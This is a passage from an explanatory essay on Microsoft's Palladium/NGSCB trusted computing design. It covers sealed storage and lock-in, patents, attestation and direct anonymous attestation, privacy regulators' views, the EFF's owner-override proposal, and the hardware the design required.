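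The fear of lock-in was also a prediction about products that did not yet exist. In July 2003 Microsoft said it was too early to know which of its applications would use the nexus. Anderson took Gates's remark that e-mail and documents were more interesting than music as a sign that lock-in was the aim, but the remark fits equally well with Microsoft's stated aim of protecting private documents. Anderson thought competition authorities might stop Microsoft from making Word encrypt everything so that only Microsoft's programs could read it, though he expected subtler methods to get past the authorities. Microsoft's recent antitrust case would have made the blanket encryption especially risky.

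### Freedom to write agents and choose a nexus

The first of Microsoft's two replies was that anyone could write an agent. In August 2002 Adam Back warned on the cryptography mailing list that sealing could control which applications worked together, and that companies could charge monopoly rents for access to programming interfaces. Biddle answered that he did not see how this would work, since anyone could write programs for Palladium with "Zero restrictions". The July 2003 FAQ also said that developers would not have to notify Microsoft or get its approval.

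That was a good answer to people who thought Palladium would run only approved software, but it did not address the objection about files. Scribe's maker could write an agent, give it to anyone who wanted it, and use every feature of the nexus, but the agent's measurement would still be c210 when it requested Quill's letter.

The other reply was that users would choose which nexus to run. According to the FAQ, they could even allow or forbid a particular nexus, identified by its hash, to perform a particular security operation. But the chip would treat a rival nexus just as it treated a patched one, so a user who switched could lose access to everything sealed under the old nexus.

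The old nexus's rule for updates would determine whether users could take their data to a new one. If an administrator could enter the measurement of any successor, the owner could choose a rival's nexus and keep everything. If the nexus accepted only successors signed by Microsoft, the owner would need Microsoft's consent. England and colleagues allowed either rule. The first would have been much better for competition, but film studios would have objected because an owner could transfer the secrets to a nexus written to copy films.

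### Licences and patents

Microsoft also qualified the freedom to choose in its FAQ, saying that anyone could write a nexus but adding in brackets that "licensing issues will be involved and licensing terms have not yet been announced". Asked whether Linux or another open source system could build a similar architecture, Microsoft said this was technically possible but that "much of the NGSCB architecture design is covered by patents". The company said it was too early to speculate about how to resolve the resulting issues.

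Microsoft was trying to patent sealing, among other things. *Saving and Retrieving Data Based on Symmetric Key Encryption* (England and Peinado, 2008) traces back to a provisional application of 17 April 2002, two months before the public heard of Palladium. A related patent with the same title describes returning decrypted data to a program only if the program is allowed to have them and the data are intact, which is the unseal operation. The full application dates from April 2003, so when the FAQ appeared three months later, nobody writing a rival nexus could know what the final patents would cover or what a licence would cost.

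Patent fees charged per copy would have been hardest on free software. A commercial company can add the fee to its price, but Linux developers let anyone copy and change their work, so they have no sales to cover the fee and often don't know how many copies exist. Even without patents, the difficulty of writing a nexus would have limited competition.

EFF found nothing in the hardware requirements that was specific to Windows, and IBM researchers had already released free software that let Linux use the existing version of the security chip to protect its keys. But Microsoft's patents were a problem for anyone who wanted to build the whole partition.

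Anderson also expected certification to be a barrier. He wrote that a laboratory would have to evaluate a modified Linux, at a price volunteers could not afford, and that each user would need a certificate specific to the chip in their own machine. This overstates what NGSCB required. Microsoft's FAQ said that the design required no central authority, and an uncertified nexus could still load and seal its own data. It might have trouble with remote services that required approved software, but a person keeping a diary on one PC would not need those services. That person would run into difficulty later, if they decided to read the diary with other software.

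## Attestation and the privacy of a machine's identity

Sealed storage protects data on the machine that sealed them, but a bank at the other end of a network connection also needs to know what software it is dealing with. On an ordinary PC, the bank can only ask the software to identify itself, and the answer can be false. Some banking sites in 2003 claimed to require Microsoft's browser, and EFF noted that customers who preferred other browsers set them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. A virus could impersonate a banking program just as easily.

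Attestation gives the bank a signed answer. England and colleagues call the basic operation *Quote*. A program supplies some data, X, and the layer beneath it adds the program's measurement and signs both:

Quote(X) = Sign with the private key (X, measurement of the caller)

Suppose the bank wants to know whether a customer's PC is running an unaltered copy of its payment agent. With the keys arranged as Microsoft described in its July 2003 FAQ, the exchange would go roughly like this:

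1. The bank picks a fresh random number, say 8317, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent gives the nexus this number and a public key that the agent has just generated.
3. The nexus adds the agent's measurement and signs everything with a key of its own.
4. The security chip signs a statement that the nexus's key belongs to a nexus with a particular measurement.
5. The agent sends the bank both signed statements, along with a certificate in which the chip's manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key.
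6. The bank checks the manufacturer's signature, then the chip's, then the nexus's. It looks for 8317 and compares both measurements with the ones it accepts.

Without the fresh number, an attacker could record a valid answer, replace the agent and then send the bank the recorded answer. The agent's public key prevents a different attack, in which a virus lets the real agent answer the bank's question and then takes over the conversation. The bank can encrypt its reply with that key, so only the agent that answered can read it. NVIDIA uses a similar exchange in its current hardware, where a request for signed measurements includes a fresh number and the component also supplies a chain of certificates.

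The bank learns which nexus and agent somebody loaded, but not whether either is free of bugs. If an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the running agent, the agent's measurement stays the same. Some other systems measure running code instead. *Attestation*, a paper on the different meanings of the word, mentions one called Copilot that hashes the kernel directly.

The bank doesn't learn who is at the keyboard either. "Pd doesn't need to know who you are to work," Biddle wrote in 2002, using the team's abbreviation for Palladium. Microsoft expected people to keep using smart cards to identify themselves, since a card and its PIN are evidence that a particular person is present. The chip authenticated only the machine and its software, so a thief with a stolen laptop could produce the same attestation as its owner.

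### Why each chip had its own key

The exchange identifies the machine, though it may not identify the user. Every security chip was to have its own RSA key pair. England and colleagues explain that this was unavoidable because two machines with the same signing key could impersonate each other.

Camenisch (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, rejects the simplest way to protect privacy, which would be to give every chip the same key so that nobody could tell them apart. If somebody extracted the key from one chip and published it, any program could pose as a chip without a bank being able to detect it.

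A unique key lets different sites recognize the same PC. Suppose someone uses one PC for banking, ordering medicine and posting on a political forum under a false name. If all three sites ask for attestation, each receives the same public key from the PC's chip. The bank knows the user's name, so if the sites compared records, they could link that name to the forum posts and the medicine orders.

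Identifying a particular machine can be useful in a data centre. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* includes the verification of hardware serial numbers among the assurances that cloud operators can offer their customers. A person browsing the web at home usually has no reason to want their machine identified.

Intel had already met this objection in 1999, when it gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. The feature ran into trouble because of the risk to privacy, according to the *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) by the Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection. *Authentic Attributes with Fine-Grained Anonymity Protection* (Stubblebine and Syverson, 2000) quotes the privacy campaigner Jason Catlett, who called the advertising firm DoubleClick's merger with a consumer data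 company "the most dangerous assault against anonymity on the Internet" since Intel's serial number.

Microsoft's FAQ said that any program with access to the processor could read Intel's serial number, and that users could not hide the number or control which software saw it. An NGSCB machine would not reveal its identity without the user's permission. This difference was important, but a site that did obtain the chip's key would have a better identifier than Intel's number, because a program can report a false serial number but can't forge the chip's signature.

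### Pseudonyms from an outside provider

Microsoft planned to protect privacy mainly by keeping the chip's key out of everyday transactions. The nexus would generate random key pairs and have outside companies certify them. The FAQ called these companies "pseudo-identity providers" and said they would not be part of Microsoft.

To get a pseudonym, the nexus would send the provider a random public key, the chip's signature on it and the manufacturer's certificate for the chip. The provider would check these and issue a new certificate showing that the random key belonged to an NGSCB machine, without identifying the machine. In step 5 above, the agent would send the bank this certificate instead of the manufacturer's. England and colleagues wrote that users could get as many pseudonyms as they wanted, so they could give the pharmacy and the forum different ones.

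Users could also set their machines to attest only to one or a few providers. In some cases they might not need a provider, because a company could certify its own machines' keys for anyone who trusted it. Microsoft expected people to use the chip's own key only to create pseudonyms and move sealed data to another machine.

The hardware had some safeguards of its own. Software needed the user's authorisation for any operation that could reveal the machine's identity, such as reading the chip's public key. The chip would perform such an operation only once after each reset, which required switching the PC off and on again. The FAQ doesn't give a reason for this limit, but it would have prevented a malicious program from reading the key repeatedly. The limit gave little protection by itself, because the owner could not replace the chip's key, and a site that had obtained it once could recognise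 the machine from then on.

Even sealed storage could have identified a machine. If the chip had always encrypted the same text in the same way, a program could have sealed the word "hello" and used the result as a serial number for the machine. England and colleagues therefore had the seal operation add random data, so that sealing the same text twice gave two different results.

### What the provider would know

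Pseudonyms hid the machine from the bank but not from the provider, which had to see the chip's key in order to certify anything. Microsoft conceded in the FAQ that providers "would have the technical means" to keep a record of which random keys belonged to which chip. For the person with the false name on the forum, such a record might look like this:

| Chip | Pseudonym | What the site knows |
|---|---|---|
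| 5521 | a90 | The bank knows the customer's name |
| 5521 | f13 | The pharmacy knows the prescriptions |
| 5521 | c77 | The forum knows the posts |

The provider would know which machine was behind each pseudonym, and the sites would know what each pseudonym had been used for. If they pooled their records, they could trace that activity to a particular machine despite the pseudonyms.

Adam Back had made this objection to the industry alliance's chip in August 2002, nearly a year before the FAQ. The chip relied on a similar company, called a *privacy certification authority*, and Back wrote that users would have to trust it not to track them or collude with software companies or other authorities. Biddle replied that Palladium had a different privacy model, because the machine would reveal its public key only to parties the user had named and trusted. But he agreed that the user did have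 to trust them. Palladium's model limited how many companies could betray the user, but did not make it harder for any of them to do so.

Camenisch points out that a provider could also expose users unintentionally, since a site that obtained the provider's records, for example through a break-in, could identify a machine. The provider would also be hard to run securely because it had to be available whenever a machine needed a new pseudonym, whereas an ordinary certification authority can work offline.

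Deleting the records would have helped, but the provider needed some of them to track how often each chip made requests. If somebody extracted a chip's key and shared it with thousands of people, the provider could notice the unusual number of requests and stop certifying that key.

Back thought that cryptography could remove the need for this trust and pointed to a system of digital credentials designed by Stefan Brands. England and colleagues likewise encouraged *zero-knowledge* methods, which would let the chip authenticate software without revealing which machine it was in.

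### Direct anonymous attestation

In 2004, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen published a method of this kind called *direct anonymous attestation* (DAA), which lets a chip prove that it has a certificate without showing the certificate to anyone. The Trusted Computing Group had already adopted DAA for version 1.2 of the TPM, which Microsoft planned to use as its security chip.

It relies on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince someone that the prover knows a secret but reveal nothing else about it. In a toy version, all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 23, and the chip's secret is f = 7. The chip has published y = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. Working back from 13 to 7 is easy here, but nobody knows a practical way to do it with numbers of realistic size. The proof then goes as follows:

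1. The chip picks a random number, r = 5, and sends t = 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c = 3.
3. The chip works out s = r − c × f = 5 − 21 = −16. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so it can add 22 and send s = 6.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ × yᶜ equals t. It computes 2⁶ × 13³ = 140,608, which leaves 9, as it should.

The verifier can't work out f from s because it doesn't know r. A cheat who doesn't know f can prepare a convincing t and s for one particular challenge, but has to guess the challenge in advance, and with realistic numbers there are far too many possible challenges to guess from.

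DAA uses a more elaborate proof of the same type. A chip first has to join the scheme by getting a certificate from an *issuer*. The issuer publishes the numbers R, S, Z and n, where n is the product of two large primes that only the issuer knows. All the arithmetic keeps the remainder after division by n. In simplified form, joining works like this:

1. The chip picks a secret, f, and a random number, u. It computes U = Rᶠ × Sᵘ and sends U to the issuer. The random number hides f.
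2. The chip uses its unique, manufacturer-certified key to show that U came from a genuine chip. It also proves in zero knowledge that it knows f and u.
3. The issuer picks a prime, e, and a random number, w. It computes A, the e-th root of Z ÷ (U × Sʷ), and sends all three to the PC. Nobody else can compute this root, because it requires knowing the two primes.
4. The chip adds u and w to get v. The PC and its chip now have a certificate that satisfies Aᵉ × Rᶠ × Sᵛ = Z.

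The issuer knows which chip has joined, but it has signed f without ever seeing it. When the bank later asks for an attestation, the PC and its chip do the following:

1. They disguise A by multiplying it by a random power of S, and adjust v so that the equation still holds. The bank therefore sees a different A each time.
2. They prove in zero knowledge that they know values of e, f and v that satisfy the equation. The proof also works as a signature on a new attestation key, which the chip can then use to sign measurements.
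3. They send a pseudonym, P = Bᶠ, where B is a number called the *base*, and prove that it contains the same f as the certificate.

The bank is now satisfied that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip. The bank can't find out which chip, even with the issuer's help, as long as some standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The issuer takes part only when the chip joins, so it doesn't have to be available for every new attestation key.

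### Choosing what can be linked

The base determines how much of a machine's activity the bank can link. Suppose the secret is again 7 and the arithmetic again uses remainders after division by 23. The bank uses base 4 and sees the pseudonym 8, the remainder of 4⁷ = 16,384. The pharmacy uses base 3 and sees 2, the remainder of 3⁷ = 2,187. Each can recognise the machine when it comes back, but with realistic numbers, neither can tell that the other's pseudonym comes from the same chip.

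If the two sites used the same base, they would see the same pseudonym and could combine their records. In the real scheme, the base is either random or computed from a name that the site supplies. A site that changes the name every day can link a machine's visits within a day but not from one day to the next. If the PC picks a random base each time, the site can't link any visits.

Pseudonyms also help a bank detect stolen secrets. When someone publishes an f extracted from a chip, the bank can blacklist it, raise the bank's own base to the power f, and reject any machine whose pseudonym matches the result. If the thief shares the secret only with friends, the bank may still notice the same pseudonym turning up too often. A bank that allows complete anonymity by accepting random bases can't make this second check. Camenisch leaves the choice to each service's operators.

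DAA answers Back's objection well, since the owner no longer has to trust a provider to keep the machine's identity secret. But the method was designed for a small, slow chip, so the PC does much of the calculation and handles all of the chip's communication. Malicious software on the PC could add an identifier to every message, which would end the owner's anonymity until the software was removed. EFF raised a related worry that the chip itself could leak information through values in its certificates without the owner noticing.

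The method was also easy to get wrong. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, a later paper by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reported severe shortcomings in the DAA functions of TPM 2.0, the next version of the chip, and found that their published security proofs were incorrect.

DAA also doesn't hide which software a machine is running. A site that can't identify the machine still receives measurements of its software and can turn away anyone using a browser it doesn't accept. Supporters of the design replied that users could decline to attest. EFF thought this unrealistic, because people who need a service are under great pressure to accept its conditions. EFF's solution, letting owners make their machines attest falsely, was much more controversial than DAA.

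### Campaigners and privacy authorities

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents about Palladium from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium* says they show that the technology embedded "unique machine identifiers", which could expose users to traffic analysis, the study of who communicates with whom and when. It compared the problem to Intel's serial number. EPIC was right about the identifiers, but its summary doesn't mention the pseudonyms meant to hide them. The same page also still listed spam filtering as a known feature of Palladium, so it is not a very reliable guide to the design.

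PIAC (2014), a Canadian consumer group, found that the certificates a site collects through attestation appeared to count as personal information under Canada's privacy act. It wrote the report some years before posting it online. It also warned that a bill the government was proposing at the time of writing could give the police access to this information with little court supervision.

Australia's privacy commissioner, Malcolm Crompton, took a milder position, although he was discussing digital rights management (DRM) in general rather than Microsoft's design. iTnews' *Privacy commissioner* reports a speech in which he told the digital industry and software pirates to stop accusing each other of foul play. He argued that DRM should protect personal information as well as intellectual property. His position allowed technical protection of films and music, provided the companies using it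 were open about its effect on privacy.

The Article 29 Working Party issued the fullest official opinion in January 2004. The opinion dealt mainly with the Trusted Computing Group's chip and named NGSCB as one possible application. The working party had met with the group several times in 2003 and was pleased that version 1.2 of the chip's specification had adopted several of its suggestions. It also acknowledged earlier contributions by France's data protection authority and the office of Alexander Dix, a German data protection commissioner.

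The working party called DAA an improvement but noted that it was optional. Each application would choose between DAA and the privacy certification authority, and a single authority might end up controlling a huge amount of information about people's identities. The working party also insisted that the word "anonymity" not be used where a site could build a profile of the user or connect the machine to a name. It wanted services to choose random identifiers first and, where they needed a name, to use it only briefly.

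The working party was also sceptical about consent. The specification gave control of the chip to its owner, and in an office the owner is the employer. Some companies in the group were telling the public that individuals had a free and full choice about using the system, which the working party said they could not claim. People at home could still buy a PC without the chip, but the working party wondered how long that would last with so much of the industry behind the chip, which might become "a necessary feature to participate in the information society".

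This objection is close to EFF's argument about pressure. It seems to me the more serious of the working party's two objections, because better cryptography can't fix it.

The Trusted Computing Group replied within two weeks, on 6 February, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *TCG article 29 reply* (2004). The working party had also asked the group to develop guidelines on data protection, and the group's best practices committee later published principles for designing and using machines with the chip. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2005) praised the document as balanced and probably the best that the group's members could agree on, but said that some of the proposed solutions would not prevent the problems.

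## Whether the owner could overrule the machine

The owner of a Palladium PC could refuse to let it attest to its software, but could not make it attest to software it was not running. Critics saw this limit as a loss of control, while the designers considered it the purpose of attestation. The public quarrel began over the simpler question of whether the machine would run unapproved software at all.

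### What the machine would run

In the first version of his FAQ, published in July 2002, Anderson wrote that the machine would not let its owner overrule it. He called the security chip "Fritz", after Senator Fritz Hollings. As the PC started, Fritz would check that the hardware was on an approved list and that the software components were signed and had no revoked serial numbers. After a significant change to the PC, the owner would have to go online to recertify it. Fritz would then hand control to Palladium.

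Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the plan "treacherous computing". In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he predicted that commercial programs would use the chip to control which other programs a person could run. He wrote that under "some versions" of the plan, which he did not specify, a particular company would have to authorise the operating system, so nobody could install a free one.

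David Safford of IBM Research had the industry alliance's chip working on a PC that ran both Windows and Linux. In *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, Safford (2002) replied that the chip only responded to requests, so it could not start or stop any software, and that neither the approved list nor the revocation list existed in the specification or in any product. Someone could write software that made such checks, but could do so on any operating system, with or without the chip. Safford was defending only the alliance's chip and left the defense of Palladium to others.

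Biddle and Microsoft mainly pointed out that the nexus took no part in starting the operating system. Microsoft added that a program could require a signed licence before it ran, but that this rule would apply only to that program. Because the nexus isolated agents from each other, one agent could not stop another from running. The company also denied that anyone could use the nexus to find and delete unlicensed software. Biddle invited Back to name anything he could do on his current PC that a Palladium PC would prevent.

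Safford and Microsoft were right about blocking. Neither the alliance's specification nor Microsoft's published design included the checks that Anderson described. EFF, which opposed important parts of both plans, also called the claim about blocking a misconception and explained why the design did not need to block programs. If the hardware keeps programs from interfering with each other, a harmful program can run without endangering the rest. Banning harmful programs would also require somebody to decide which ones they were.

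Anderson partly corrected the account in the second version of the FAQ, in August 2003. He described Fritz as a passive component that stored a hash of the machine's state, and accepted that unprotected programs might still run. But he now said the nexus handled the approved list and the checks on signatures and serial numbers. This still didn't match Microsoft's design, which had no list of approved products.

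Microsoft was partly to blame for the confusion. Back (2002), in *dangers of TCPA/palladium*, explained that critics had few documents about Palladium, so they assumed it did whatever the alliance's documents proposed. Biddle agreed that the shortage of information was a problem.

The critics had a better case about deletion. Anderson suggested that a media player might delete pirated music on instructions from a remote server. Lucky Green, another critic, imagined a program that downloaded a list of banned documents and refused to display them. EFF pointed out that NGSCB had no such feature and that a developer would have to build it into the program. But while the owner of an ordinary PC could alter the program to ignore the list, on an NGSCB machine the altered program could not unseal the documents. Microsoft could therefore truthfully say that the nexus would not police anyone's files,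 even though an agent could police the files it had sealed.

### Services that choose their customers' software

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier gave Palladium a mixed verdict in the August 2002 issue of his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2002). He warned that little was known for certain and that all of it could be wrong. He found the privacy controls better than he had expected and welcomed Microsoft's promise to publish the core code. He did not think Microsoft would dare to prevent Linux from running. But he expected large security holes, which would be harder to fix if they were in the hardware, and he was sure that Microsoft saw Palladium as a way to extend its market share.

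Microsoft said that an owner could stop other people from setting up protected areas on the computer. Schneier's main worry was that ordinary people could not do this in practice and still enjoy "the richness of the Internet", although he thought the US National Security Agency could buy these machines and keep everyone else out. He liked a lot about Palladium, but a lot of it also scared him.

The gap exists because other people can refuse to deal with a machine even if it runs any software its owner chooses. Suppose someone replaces Windows with Linux and runs a nexus written for it. All their programs work, and they then try to use three services.

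A bank might accept connections only from PCs that attest to running Microsoft's nexus with the bank's own agent. If the owner runs a different nexus, the PC truthfully reports it and the bank ends the connection. The bank also ends the connection if the owner declines to attest.

Anderson gives the example of renting *Snow White* from Disney. Disney's server checks that the PC is running an authorised player, then sends the film encrypted with a key that only this player can obtain. Disney can limit authorisation to players whose makers accept its conditions, such as collecting a dollar for each viewing or refusing to play the film in some countries.

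Finally, they try to open a document on the Windows file server at work. EFF's example is Samba, a free program whose developers studied how Windows computers share files so they could make it compatible. It lets a Linux machine use a Windows file server or take the place of one. A server that requires attestation can reject Samba's connection even if Samba follows the protocol perfectly.

Nothing on the PC has blocked any software, but the owner may well go back to Windows. Earlier attempts at this kind of exclusion had failed because services could not verify which software a user was running. When MSN, Microsoft's online service, briefly refused to serve pages to rival browsers, their users got in with the same disguise that worked on banking sites. Attestation would have prevented this. Stallman later gave the example of some phone banking apps that will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified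 version of Android.

Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, uses an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling to compare computing without attestation to a secret ballot. Voters who cannot prove how they voted are hard to bribe or threaten, because nobody can tell whether they complied. Similarly, a website cannot punish people for using the wrong software if it can't find out what they use. It can't punish them for keeping quiet either, since they couldn't prove what they use. Attestation lets owners prove what they are running, so others can start to demand the proof.

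Schoen argued that Intel's plan to let people opt in to its own version of the hardware features did not solve the problem. Once enough customers could attest, a service might require attestation from everyone, and people who had never opted in would lose a service they already used. The alliance had suggested something similar in a January 2000 white paper, in which a service provider checks a subscriber's machine before delivering content.

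Exclusion can also happen when no company wants to hurt its rivals. Schoen (2004) points out in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* that finding out whether an unfamiliar nexus is safe could cost millions of dollars. Suppose a bank earns $40 a year from each online customer, and examining a Linux nexus would cost $1 million. If 5,000 customers use that nexus, they bring in $200,000 a year, so the bank would need five years to recover the cost. It will probably examine only Microsoft's nexus. Some of the 5,000 will then switch to Windows, which gives the next bank even less reason to examine the Linux one.

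Samba's developers could do all the work of making their program compatible without Microsoft's help. Attestation would also require whoever ran the server to approve Samba, and to approve it again after each change. Schoen argues that this shifts part of the work to the people with the least reason to do it.

Even people who welcome outside developers can end up excluding them. The source code of Netrek, an online game, is public, so anyone can write a new version of the player's program. But the game's servers accept only approved versions, because a modified one could show a player things the rules are meant to hide. The game's developers wanted to keep play fair while allowing independent programs, which meant more checking for each new program.

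A blogger who supported trusted computing, the general name for these technologies, answered in *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) that nobody had to use a service that required attestation. The blogger also thought EFF was making the wrong comparison, because better protection would make some new services profitable, so the alternative to a restricted service might be no service. If customers hated the restrictions, a competitor could attract them by offering the same service without restrictions.

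This argument works well for a film that the studio would otherwise have kept off the internet, but it is much weaker for online banking, which people could already use with any browser. Competition also helps less when only one company can supply the product. Schoen quotes Karen Coyle's example of a reader who wants the *New York Times* but dislikes its privacy practices, and who has little use for a different newspaper.

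The Trusted Computing Group condemned "coercion" to make people use the chip, but its 2004 draft principles allowed it where appropriate and suggested that a bank that did not insist on attestation might soon become insolvent. Schoen replied that banks were managing without attestation. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the group described its principles as guidance and had no way to enforce them. It owned no patents on the technology, so it could not set conditions in a licence. Anderson thought it should have organised itself so that it could.

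### Whether NGSCB was DRM

Many critics described the project as digital rights management (DRM). Microsoft answered in its FAQ that "NGSCB is not DRM". The company defined a DRM system as one that keeps enforcing the supplier's policies even if the owner later tries to subvert them. NGSCB contained no such policies. It offered isolation and a place to keep secrets, which developers could use to build a DRM system or something else. Existing MP3 files would play as before.

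Microsoft also contrasted its design with proposals to require every machine to include a monitoring system that could disable programs or content. It said that no agent in NGSCB could monitor or disable other software without the user's permission.

But Microsoft had a commercial reason to support DRM. According to the notes in *Palladium summary?*, it believed that Windows would otherwise be at a disadvantage against consumer electronics that offered DRM to publishers. Schneier thought that Microsoft needed media companies to release their work on its platforms and had clearly designed Palladium with DRM in mind.

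EFF explained how all four features would help enforce restrictions on a film. Isolation would stop the owner from copying the decrypted film out of memory. The secure path would stop other programs from recording the screen, and sealed storage would tie the downloaded file to one player. Attestation mattered most because it would ensure that the film went only to a player that enforced the restrictions, so the owner couldn't substitute one that ignored them.

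Safford thought DRM was "stupid", because it could never work and it took away rights that consumers already had. Four Microsoft researchers similarly argued, in a paper discussed in Princeton CITP's *DarkNet*, that once people can share files freely, a single unprotected copy is enough to defeat the protection. But Safford did not think the possibility of using the alliance's chip for DRM was a reason to reject it, any more than terrorists' use of encryption was a reason to ban encryption. The chip protected the owner's keys against viruses. Its designers had not tried to make it resist an owner with physical access, so it was not very suitable for DRM.

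Stallman's essay suggests a reply to the comparison with encryption. If someone sends a document encrypted with GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program, the recipient can decrypt it and then copy or forward it like any other file. A DRM program may use equally strong encryption, but it also protects the document against the recipient, who can read it but does not get an ordinary copy.

Microsoft was right that DRM was only one application of NGSCB. This did not answer the critics' main complaint, because Microsoft's own definition of DRM included resisting the owner, and NGSCB would have given any program a way to do that. Such resistance is sometimes useful. Anderson quotes Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe, on the example of a car's odometer, which should be hard for the owner to turn back before selling the car. Needham accepted that DRM on a PC likewise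 meant treating the user as the enemy, which EFF wanted to prevent.

### Letting the owner give a false answer

People working on trusted computing had asked EFF how to redesign it so that it mainly helped users trust their own computers. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) gave an early outline of Schoen's answer, which he called *owner override*. EFF published the full proposal in October 2003.

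The owner would be able to make the security chip attest to software that was not running. Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, describes how this would work with the chip's registers, where it stores measurements. The owner, while physically at the machine, could tell the chip to sign an attestation as if the registers held other values. Suppose that a bank accepts Microsoft's nexus, which measures 52d0, and the owner is running a Linux nexus that measures b7e1:

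1. The bank sends a fresh random number and asks for an attestation.
2. The owner proves to the chip that they are the owner and are present, and chooses 52d0.
3. The chip signs 52d0 and the random number with its usual key.
4. The bank checks the signature and accepts the connection.

The bank cannot tell that the owner has intervened. A virus could not do the same, because it could not meet the chip's requirement in step 2. If a virus altered the nexus so that it measured 8f36, the chip would report 8f36 and the bank could warn the customer. An attestation would therefore prove only that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge.

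EFF listed the uses that would survive this change and those that would not:

| Use | Ordinary attestation | With owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A bank detects a virus in a customer's software | Possible | Possible |
| A company checks the software on its own PCs | Possible | Possible |
| A film service enforces its rules on a customer's PC | Possible | Not possible |
| A game server detects a player's modified program | Possible | Not possible |
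| A research project makes sure that volunteers' PCs do its calculations honestly | Possible | Not possible |

The last three uses fail because they require the owner to prove something to a stranger. An honest player could still send a true attestation, but it would be worthless as evidence because a cheat could send an identical one. EFF accepted these losses because override took away nothing that PCs could already do, and because EFF thought keeping the owner in control was worth more.

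EFF also conceded that override would make it hard to protect people from their own mistakes. A swindler might persuade someone to install a fake banking program and override the attestation. The bank would see the approved measurement and have no reason to warn the customer. Schoen acknowledged in 2004 that designing a suitable interface would take research that nobody had yet done.

Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed the idea as a small change that would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security. Schoen wrote that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had so far "resisted" it.

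### Objections and alternatives

The pro-trusted-computing blogger compared owner override to fixing the limitations of digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. The blogger argued that if owners could put anything in an attestation, EFF might as well ask for the feature's removal. The blogger also thought EFF had chosen the wrong target, because sealed storage was the main cause of lock-in.

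The comparison with forgery goes too far, because a virus still could not forge anything. But Schoen later accepted that the group could remove attestation and keep most of its benefits. The owner would start the PC from a disk known to be safe, create a secret, and seal it for the approved software. The software could later identify itself by unsealing the secret and using it to answer a challenge. An altered program could not unseal it. A stranger would learn nothing from this exchange, because only the owner would know what the secret meant. The owner's company, or a bank that trusted the owner, could still rely on the exchange.

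Stefan Bechtold, who wrote on law and DRM, noted in *Owner Override* (2003) that override would not stop a company from excluding rivals. The company could give its own program a shared secret, protect the secret with sealed storage, and set its server to deal only with programs that had it. He thought override would also go too far, because it would make the technology useless for DRM and for any other service that had to guard against dishonest users. Bechtold was fairly critical of DRM but did not want to rule it out. He also warned that laws against circumventing copy protection might make some overrides illegal.

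Bechtold suggested regulating the companies instead. Machines would always attest truthfully, but a service could reject one only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could not exclude Yahoo's messaging program from its network if that program was as secure as AOL's. Similarly, the settlement of Microsoft's US antitrust case let the company withhold some technical information to protect security, but not simply to prevent competition.

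A rule like this would preserve the uses that would be lost with override, but somebody would have to decide whether a company's reasons were genuine. Bechtold admitted that companies could easily present an anticompetitive decision as a security measure, and that the United States was unlikely to adopt the rule soon. He was not sure which approach was better. A practical advantage of override is that owners can use it without first winning a dispute over the company's motives.

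Members of the Trusted Computing Group raised a different problem. A manufacturer might want to send secret designs to a subcontractor and make sure the subcontractor's PCs enforced their contract, but a subcontractor that owned those PCs could override the attestation. In 2004 Schoen looked for ways to allow such arrangements between companies without letting services demand attestations from the general public. One was for independent organisations to certify machines only for named partners, though he had not worked out the details.

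He also proposed "slow attestations", which would be slow to check. The chip would add a random value to the measurements before signing them, but would not send that value, so the recipient would have to try possible values until the signature matched. With about a million possible values, each taking a thousandth of a second to try, a check would take nearly nine minutes on average. The manufacturer could check ten subcontractors in an hour and a half, but a film service with a million customers would need more than 16 years of computing time to check them all.

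A large company could divide this work among many computers. Schoen therefore suggested a type of puzzle, devised by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner, that takes about as long to solve on many computers as on one. This would slow each check, but the film service could still give each customer's puzzle to a different computer. Mass checking would be expensive, but that might not deter the service if the films were valuable.

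### When the owner is somebody else

Override gives control to a machine's owner, who may not be its user. In an office, the employer normally owns the PCs. An employee without the owner's credentials could not override anything, so the company could still require approved software on every machine that connected to its network. EFF presented this as an answer to companies that feared losing control of their networks.

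Override would not protect an employee whose employer owned the PC, because only the employer could override its attestations. Stallman imagines a boss who e-mails a risky order that later becomes unreadable, leaving the employee with no way to show who made the decision. Microsoft's promises about control had the same limit, because its FAQ gave the final say over what ran on a machine to the owner, "whether an individual or enterprise".

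Ownership could also be unclear outside the office. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society pointed out in 2005 that mobile phone companies had reasons to treat the handset as part of their network, and to regard themselves as its owner and the customer as only its user. The Trusted Computing Group proposed dividing the chip's functions so that each owner controlled only the appropriate ones, but did not explain who would decide what was appropriate. If the phone company counted as the owner for attestation, it would also control the override, even on a phone the customer had paid for.

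## The hardware it needed, from processor to keyboard

The arguments about override concerned a machine that nobody could yet buy. Microsoft could write the nexus by itself, but the nexus could not protect anything until other companies had changed most of the PC's main components. In its July 2003 FAQ, Microsoft listed four kinds of hardware that needed a redesign and one new chip:

| Part | Change | Purpose |
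|---|---|---|
| Processor | A second, "trusted" mode | Keeps Windows out of the memory of the nexus and its agents |
| Chipset, including the memory controller | A check on requests from devices | Stops a network card or disk from copying that memory |
| Security chip | A new version of the TPM | Holds the keys for sealing and attestation |
| Graphics hardware | A protected region of the screen | Keeps other programs from reading or altering what an agent displays |
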